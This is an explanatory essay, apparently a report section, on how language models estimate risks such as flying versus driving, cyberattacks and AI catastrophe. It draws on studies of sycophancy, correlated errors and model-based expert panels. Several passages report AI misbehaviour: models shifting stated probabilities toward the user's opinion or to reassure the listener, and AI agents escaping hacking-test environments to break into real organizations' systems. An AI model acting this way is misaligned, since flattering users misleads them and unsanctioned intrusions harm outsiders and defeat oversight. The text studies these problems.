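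The models' average percentages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, while people's add up to 85, so the gaps between models and people on the two words total about 11 percentage points. For "probable" and "improbable", the gaps total about 7 points. The gap is about 2 points larger for the negative words, but with only 19 models this difference could be due to chance.

If a model calls a theft "unlikely" when it puts the chance at 25 percent, a reader might therefore take it to mean about 20 percent. This assumes that models choose words the same way they interpret them. To test this, each model turned a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turned the word back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. Llama 3 8B was off by 28, which is worse than always answering 50.

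The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. Some people take the word to mean almost zero and others about 50 percent, so a traveler who reads that theft is "possible" at their destination learns little about how likely it is.

For the choice between flying and driving, these gaps matter less than the vagueness of the words. A fatal accident is "very unlikely" either way, so the phrase hides the 180-fold difference in risk. A reader who took it to mean 1 percent would overestimate the risk of the flight by a factor of more than 500,000. When risks are described in words, readers are therefore more likely to overestimate very rare hazards and to be falsely reassured about fairly common ones, such as a drug's side effects.

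### When the user is afraid

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. It is hard to measure because a user's opinion can also be evidence. A passenger who mentions that the pilot smelled of alcohol gives the model a reason to raise its estimate of the risk, but one who only says "I'm terrified of flying" does not.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to distinguish sycophancy from a reasonable response to evidence. They asked models for the probability of an outcome when the prompt contained no opinion, when a third person predicted the outcome, and when the user predicted it. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a custom was acceptable. The researchers measured changes in log-odds, the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The last column of the table shows what a starting estimate of 10 percent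 would become after each model's total change.

| Model | Change with a third person's opinion | Further change when the opinion is the user's | What 10% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 14% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 26% |

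The two smallest models moved toward the prediction only when it came from the user. GPT-4o mini moved toward it whoever it came from, and attributing it to the user added little. A further change of 0.07 raises the odds by about 7 percent, which would change the traveler's road risk from one in 310,000 to about one in 290,000. *BASIL* is good evidence that sycophancy can change the probabilities models state, but the effect in the two commercial models was small, and the study did not include hazards or frightened users.

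The user's opinion sometimes made the models more consistent. Atwell and colleagues compared each answer with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's other estimates. The user's opinion usually increased the error when the model's estimate was already too high and reduced it when the estimate was too low, though the user's opinion was a bad reason for the estimate to change.

Fear can also affect a model's advice. *SyPS* (2026) argues that a model should adapt its tone to the user's emotions without letting pressure to agree determine its judgment. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) describes how six commercial models responded to distressed users who wanted approval for premature decisions. Only Claude Opus became more cautious.

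Cautious answers can also do harm. Guo and colleagues argue that "better safe than sorry" answers can worsen anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, though their test had only 21 questions. Advice to avoid flying would sound cautious but lead the nervous traveler to the more dangerous choice.

### Whether the answer changes people's minds

The experiment that comes closest to testing users' own risk estimates is about medical urgency. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name the likely conditions and choose a response, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

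Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, and the control group did better than these users. Both groups tended to underestimate the problem's urgency, with no significant difference between them. Users often left out important details, and they did not always include a relevant condition in their answer even when a model had mentioned it. A newer model might ask better questions, but the results show that a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what its users will believe.

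Models can change people's beliefs by arguing with them at length. *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories* describes experiments in which 2,190 people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by 20 percent on average. The Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024) reports that the effect lasted at least two months, and that belief fell by only 1 percent among controls, who talked to the chatbot about neutral topics. But the model argued against each person's theory, which is very different from answering one question about the risk of a flight.

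Other experiments found different effects when a model confirms what people already think. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people estimated from images whether someone was over 21. Those who were already fairly confident barely changed their estimates when an AI agreed with them, but people changed more when it disagreed. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to find the rule behind a number sequence. Their confidence rose by 9.5 points when the feedback fit their guess and fell by 20.6 points when it didn't. GPT's default feedback raised confidence about as much as feedback meant to confirm the guess.

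Neither experiment involved hazards, but disagreement had a clear effect in both. A chatbot that contradicts the traveler by citing the actual death rates might therefore change their estimate. Researchers could test this by asking people to estimate the chance of dying on a flight before they use a chatbot, immediately afterward and a month later.

### Why a shared error is different

When travelers judge the danger of flying for themselves, some will overestimate it and others will underestimate it. These errors partly cancel out in a group, and a friend can correct a traveler's estimate. If everyone asks the same model and it exaggerates the danger, they all err in the same direction, and asking a friend who used the model does not help. At the 2023 rates, if a million people drove 600 miles instead of flying, there would be about three more deaths.

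Averaging people's estimates reduces error less when their errors are more correlated. If *N* people make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *N*) times that of one person. For 1,000 people, the average has 3 percent of one person's typical error if their errors are uncorrelated, 45 percent if the correlation is 0.2, and 88 percent if it is 0.77.

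Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1) from the forecast. A surprising outcome therefore gives everyone an error in the same direction, and two forecasters who always answered 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors.

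Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choices. More accurate models agreed more often. Part of this agreement is probably because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but a second chatbot is still a weaker check than it seems. Another copy of the same model is weaker still. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

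Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website, but the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. These forecasters were also more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. Before ChatGPT's release, the forecasters' errors across five topics had resembled the models' (correlation 0.87). Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training text. Five topics are too few to establish this explanation, and surprising events could have produced the same pattern.

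A shared error does have one advantage, which is that a developer can correct it for every user at once.

### Which remedies help

The traveler could ask for the death rate per mile, along with the type of flight and the years it covers, before mentioning their fear or asking for advice. Rebitschek and colleagues found that prompts with more specific questions produced much better answers. A short reminder to ask about the possible consequences of medical options helped moderately. The researchers did not test the order of questions, but the *BASIL* results are a reason to get the figure before giving an opinion. Asking for a number also avoids the problem with words like "unlikely".

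Looking up official statistics should work well when a table matches the question. Web search often failed to help in Hobor and colleagues' trial, but questions about travel deaths are simpler than many of those in the trial. A model still has to check the date, since the Bureau of Transportation Statistics table mentioned above ends in 2015.

Adding up a model's estimates for subgroups, as Wolf and colleagues did, can produce large errors if the model's estimates are less accurate for the subgroups than for the whole population. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026), a model's estimate for one workplace survey question was off by 1.9 percentage points for the whole population but by 42.7 points for women with traditional values.

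The subgroup method may be more useful as a warning that an estimate is unreliable. For all seven models in Potash's tests, direct answers tended to have larger errors when they were further from the calculated ones. This is partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth, but a user can check the gap without knowing the right figure. A small gap is less informative, since consistent answers can still be wrong.

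Asking for several estimates at once does not reliably reduce error. Jhang's November 2026 study, which found larger errors when models had to give weights, also included 45 preregistered tests on several kinds of bias. Only 11 confirmed an effect in either direction, and the one clearly large effect was harmful. When a prompt stated that an event had happened and asked for its probability, asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about 10 points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4. Having models work through the calculation step by step did better, with errors close to zero on some problems, but this requires the right figures to start with.

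Developers could also train models to resist sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers, which cut the extra effect of the user's opinion, compared with a third person's, from 1.16 to 0.12. But the gap shrank mostly because the third person's opinion came to sway the model more, with its effect rising from about zero to 0.66. A second training method reduced the total effect of the user's opinion more reliably.

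### What death rates leave out

A traveler who knows the death rates might still choose to drive, and that isn't necessarily a mistake, because death rates don't cover everything that matters. They leave out injuries, for example, though counting those gives the traveler another reason to worry about driving. USAFacts gives 42 injuries per 100 million passenger miles in cars and trucks, or about one chance in 4,000 on this trip.

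Some people prefer driving to flying because it gives them more control. Drivers can slow down, rest or wait for better weather, so a careful driver's risk is probably below average. But even at a tenth of the average death rate, driving would be about 18 times as deadly per mile as flying. Someone could know this and still prefer to drive because they dislike depending on a pilot.

It also matters who gets hurt and how. Drivers can kill pedestrians as well as themselves, and parents may accept a risk for themselves but not for a child. Travelers worried about crime may reasonably try harder to avoid an assault than an equally harmful fall, because an assault is a wrong that someone does to them. A city's murder rate would be a poor answer for someone worried about sexual assault.

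Dread is harder to weigh, because several hours of terror on a plane matter however unlikely a crash is, but the terror may come partly from news coverage of crashes. If a model raises its risk estimate to match the traveler's dread, it may reproduce the distortion from that coverage. It should give the same death rates to every traveler making the same trip and ask separately what else matters to them. Someone who is afraid because they think planes often crash may then decide to fly, while someone who can't bear being shut in a cabin may reasonably accept the higher risk of driving.

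## Model estimates of the risks from AI

Anyone can check a model's estimate of the risk of flying against the recorded death rate, but no recorded rate exists for disasters caused by AI. If a model puts the chance of such a disaster at 10 percent, nobody can show that the figure is too high or too low, so "distortion" has to mean something other than distance from a known rate.

An estimate can be called distorted if it changes with something that has no bearing on the risk. Suppose researchers trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's text included ten times as many novels about rogue machines. The real risk is the same for both copies, so it cancels out of the comparison. In the hazard regression, the difference between the two log estimates would be *c* × log(10), so researchers could calculate the coverage effect *c* without knowing the base rate. The experiment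 would not show which copy's estimate was closer to the truth. Researchers can also detect contradictions within a set of estimates without knowing the real risk.

Some AI risks involve events that people can count, such as attacks through software flaws that AI helped to find. Others have no precedent, such as a large-scale loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. As with other rare and large events, the lack of past cases does not mean that the risk is low.

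### More flaws, but how many more attacks?

Software vulnerabilities are flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that more than 100,000 new ones had entered the public record by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The count comes from the security company VulnCheck, which believes that researchers found most of the flaws with AI's help. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, puts the exact count at 100,222 and adds that attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 percent.

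The number of exploited flaws grew because the total number of flaws grew while the share exploited held steady at 1.4 percent. A reader who saw only the first number might wrongly conclude that the danger had doubled, and one who saw only the share might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

How fast that number is growing depends on who counts and over what period. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyzes VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Cisco's security researchers, who use the US government's list of exploited flaws. Google counted 141 flaws that were both new and exploited from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The last row of the table is calculated from VulnCheck's two totals and assumes that the company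 counted the same way all year.

| Count | Periods compared | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with the six months before | +45% | +10% |
| Cisco | October 2026 with a year earlier | +105% | +37% |
| Google, monthly average | January–August 2026 with 2025 | – | +67% |
| VulnCheck, monthly average | July to mid-November 2026 with the first half | about +145% | about +135% |

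Up to the summer, exploited flaws increased much more slowly than published ones. Since then, the two seem to have risen almost together. The share is "steady" only over a short period, since Garrity puts it at 2.7 percent in late 2023. CyberScoop reports a lower figure, about 1 percent for 2025, but it counts only flaws published that year, while Garrity's ratio also includes older flaws that attackers began to use.

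Evidence of attacks arrives late as well. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added the median exploited flaw to its list 80 days after publication. Many of the flaws published in October have therefore not had time to appear there. Garrity partly avoids this problem by counting only flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication. He counts about 200 for the first half of 2026, in line with his figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. He also finds that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3 percent) of 1,061 flaws that researchers attributed to AI-assisted discovery, close to the rate for all flaws.

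None of these figures measures harm. An exploited flaw might affect a few websites or thousands of companies. Microsoft's October release listed 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already exploited, but these counts don't show how much damage that flaw caused.

This makes vulnerabilities a good subject for testing a model, if the questions are precise. A tester could ask separately for the number of flaws published in a given half-year, the number on a named list of exploited flaws, and the ratio between them. If headlines about record numbers of flaws had distorted the model's estimates, it should get the first figure roughly right and exaggerate the second. If its training text ended in 2025, it should underestimate both. A vague question such as "How much more dangerous has AI made the internet this year?" could not distinguish these errors, because one could find a count to support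 almost any answer.

### Break-ins without a denominator

The public knows of some cases in which AI agents broke into outside systems during tests, but very little about how often this could have happened and didn't. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a hacking test and gained access to a real organization's systems. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the three incidents.

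Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, which the company found in August among transcripts that the earlier search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further cases as serious as the four.

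The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking challenge 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. In nine of the runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| What the searchers or testers looked at | Events | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 hacking-test runs that might have had internet access | 6 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
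| About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 4 incidents | 1 in 120 million |
| 43 runs of one challenge with internet access switched on | 9 runs | 1 in 5 |

The rate in the last row is about 5,000 times the rate in the first, and neither is a base rate for AI agents in general. A break-in during a test requires a working internet connection, a real system within reach, and a task that gives the model a reason to access that system. Anthropic believed that its 141,006 runs could have had internet access, but fewer may have actually had it. If only 600 did, the rate among those would be 1 in 100. In the British tests, internet access was deliberate, the developer's usual safeguards against hacking were off, and all 43 runs used the same model on the same challenge. "Unsanctioned actions" may also cover more than gaining access to someone's system.

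The number of events is also uncertain, because the count depends on which companies look for them. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and it encouraged other companies to conduct their own. A company that never searches its records will report no incidents, whether or not any occurred.

News stories about such cases lead with the events. TechSpot put the three hacked organizations in its headline and mentioned the 141,006 runs only below it. A model that learned from headlines would therefore reproduce the number of incidents more reliably than the number of runs. But an answer closer to 1 in 5 than to 1 in 23,500 would not by itself show distortion. The tester's question would first have to specify which runs to count, for example runs of a hacking test in which the model had a live connection and no safeguards.

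### Which AI risks the news covers

Researchers can't calculate whether coverage of AI risks is out of proportion to the risks without knowing how often the harms occur, but they can measure how coverage differs between countries. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles that described harms from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mention each category, and one article can count toward several.

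| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Misuse by malicious people | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

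Relying too heavily on AI and losing human autonomy, which form a single category, got the least attention, at 9.3 percent of articles overall.

Within the United States, coverage also varied with the politics of the outlet. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 25.7 percent of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.7 percent from left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets more often covered misuse (43.1 against 36.2 percent) and discrimination (36.1 against 24.9 percent). In their coverage of discrimination, right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets wrote about lending software biased against applicants of color. When covering failures of AI systems themselves, left-wing outlets tended to describe unreliable products and weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control.

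That last contrast matters for language models because two articles in the same category could push an estimate of catastrophe in different directions, which a count of articles by category would not show. The political comparison also relies on few articles at the extremes, since right-wing outlets supplied only 5.8 percent of the 7,893 American articles. The researchers could download just 17.5 percent of the articles they had selected, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so the sample leans toward free news sites.

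The influence of these national differences on a model would be hard to detect. The largest gap in the table, between South Africa and Israel on economic and related harms, is a factor of 1.8. If *c* were 0.5, a model trained on news with the South African balance would give an estimate about 1.3 times that of a model trained on news with the Israeli balance. Rewording the question could easily have a larger effect, and real models learn from a mix of articles from all six countries.

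### Models in place of expert panels

When there is no count of how often something happens, risk analysts often ask experts to estimate the risk. In the Delphi method, each expert gives an estimate and the reasons for it, sees an anonymous summary of the others' answers, and then revises the estimate. This takes months, so researchers have tried using language models as the experts.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides the risk from a type of cyberattack into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine security experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had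 an AI able to solve a particular test problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions in the role of five different experts.

The model's estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. Total risk is the product of the factors, so these gaps compound. If a model matched the experts on the chance of success but put the other three factors at half the experts' figures, its total would be one-eighth of theirs. In the study, the experts' estimated increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's, despite the close match on probabilities.

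The model's estimates were also inconsistent with one another. The prompt specified that the attackers' AI could solve the named problem and all the easier ones, so a harder problem always meant a more capable AI. The experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with difficulty, but the model's sometimes fell. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates may have reflected the problems' difficulty better than their own ranking did. That would explain a smaller rise than expected, but not a fall, because an AI that can solve an extra problem is no less useful to an attacker. They also suggest that the estimates reflected how relevant each problem was to the attack, which seems more likely. The experts could keep their answers in order more easily because they had seen all the problems at once.

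In two of the nine scenarios, Sonnet 4.5's figures implied that the best AI of 2025 made attacks less damaging overall, partly because it expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and partly because the ranges it gave were often too narrow. Suppose an attack usually costs $100,000 but has a 5 percent chance of costing $10 million. The average cost is $595,000. An estimator who gives the same typical figure but leaves out the rare disaster gets an average near $100,000, and so appears to predict that AI reduces the damage.

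Only nine of the 43 invited experts accepted, and they could be the ones who were wrong, since nobody knows the true values in this study. *Scalable Delphi* therefore included a test with known answers. Its panels saw the scores of several AI agents on a hacking benchmark and estimated the score of one agent that the researchers had left out. Across three benchmarks, the estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' scores.

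The panels did this well because they recognized the agents. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell to −0.22, −0.40 and 0.30 on the three benchmarks. The negative figures look worse than they are, because leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest, so anyone who guesses near that average will tend to guess low when the answer is high. With the names, the models could use what they knew about which AI systems are strong. This knowledge is real, but it concerns a much-discussed subject, and estimating how many criminals will take up ransomware is a different kind of task.

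*Scalable Delphi* also compared its panels with human experts, including those in the ransomware study. For attackers with very capable AI, Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases in the number of attackers and attempts than the experts did, whereas Sonnet 4.5, from the same developer, had given lower estimates than the experts for the same scenario. In an earlier study on malware, two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, more than either model differed from the first panel.

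Giving the models different expert roles added little variety to their answers. In the first round, answers from the same model in different roles were 2.4 points apart on average, while answers from different models in the same role were 4.8 points apart. After the panelists saw a summary of each other's reasoning, these gaps narrowed to 0.5 and 4.4 points.

One apparent underestimate came from a misunderstanding of the question. The briefing for the ransomware scenario stated that 30 percent of victims pay a ransom of $550,000. When asked about the ransom, most of the simulated experts started from the average over all victims, $165,000, instead of the $550,000 per payment. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the experts' median. Without the written reasoning, the low estimates could have been mistaken for a tendency to play down the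 harm from AI.

### Loss of control and the audience's nerves

Questions about loss of control have no benchmark score that researchers could hide and then reveal. A small, informal experiment with GPT-4o shows how easily estimates on such questions may change. The experimenter asked the model for the probability that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, would be solved before 2040. The prompt described the audience as either a researcher or a policymaker, and half of the prompts added that the model was trying to reassure that person. The experimenter ran each of the four versions eight times, in separate conversations.

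It made little difference whether the audience was a researcher or a policymaker. For both, the instruction to reassure raised the estimate by nearly 30 percent (apparently percentage points). When the question was repeated within one conversation, the estimate fell if the model had been told to reassure and rose if it had not.

The date on which someone solves alignment doesn't depend on who is asking, so we can call this distortion without knowing a base rate. It isn't evidence of media influence, though, because a model told to reassure someone may simply be following instructions. The experiment also covered only one model, which is now old, and "solved" could mean many things. A better version would ask for the probability of a defined event and put the request for reassurance in a separate instruction about tone. If the probability still changed, the model would be adjusting its factual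 claims to suit the audience.

### Too alarming, too calm or secondhand

Much of the text about AI is dramatic, from plots of films about killer robots to reports of agents hacking companies, and training on it could lead a model to overestimate the risks. The clearest evidence would be a higher estimate from a copy of the model trained on the extra novels about rogue machines. For risks that can be counted, a model with this problem should overestimate how often attacks involving AI occur, compared with equally common attacks that don't involve it. Existing results give this worry limited support. Sonnet 4.5 rated risks lower than the security experts did, and other models rated general security risks lower than professionals did, but Opus 4.1 sometimes gave higher ratings.

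A model could also underestimate risk because its information is out of date. When explaining its estimates for the scenario about attacks on large infrastructure, Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote that current AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits. Within a year, OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a test environment. A tester could check for this problem by giving the model an up-to-date summary of what AI systems can do and asking again. If the estimate rises sharply, and models with more recent training text give higher estimates without the summary, outdated knowledge is the likely cause.

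Training after the initial next-word stage might have the same effect. An AI company has a commercial reason to prefer a model that doesn't frighten customers, though a company that advertises its concern for safety might prefer the opposite. A lower estimate from a company's own model is weak evidence of either effect. Comparing the same model before and after this later training would provide much stronger evidence, especially if its estimates changed for AI but not for pandemics or nuclear war. Asking about rival companies' products would also help, since ChatGPT and Gemini rated press freedom in their home country generously.

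The remaining possibility is that models repeat the experts they have read. This may be the most sensible approach when nobody has better information, but a model's agreement with experts would then add nothing to what they had already said. *Scalable Delphi* reduced this problem in its two cybersecurity comparisons by choosing studies published after the models' training data ended. The models couldn't have copied those answers, but they could still have learned the same experts' views from earlier publications. A tester could check for repetition by changing the facts of a scenario so that the usual expert figure no longer applies, for instance by halving the number of capable attackers. A model that is repeating experts should stay near that figure instead of adjusting its answer to the new facts.

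These influences can act together. A model with outdated facts and a bias toward dramatic stories might match the experts' average estimate by chance, so a match can't rule out any of these influences.

Experts' views also change. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Every author judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Before that, the author with the shortest forecast had given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. These forecasts concern AI's capabilities, not harm, but many estimates of catastrophic risk depend on them.

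A model trained in the summer of 2026 that repeated the group's earlier view would have matched these experts in October and looked complacent by mid-November, though the model had not changed. Had the forecasters moved the other way, the same answer would have looked alarmist. A fair comparison is with what experts believed when the model's training text ended, or with a current panel after the model has been given the same evidence. *Scalable Delphi* did something close to the second with estimates of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. Adding observations from after the original 2018 expert study lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11 to 28 percent. Measured against the 2018 panel, the lower estimates would count as a growing error, although the model had only taken account of newer data.
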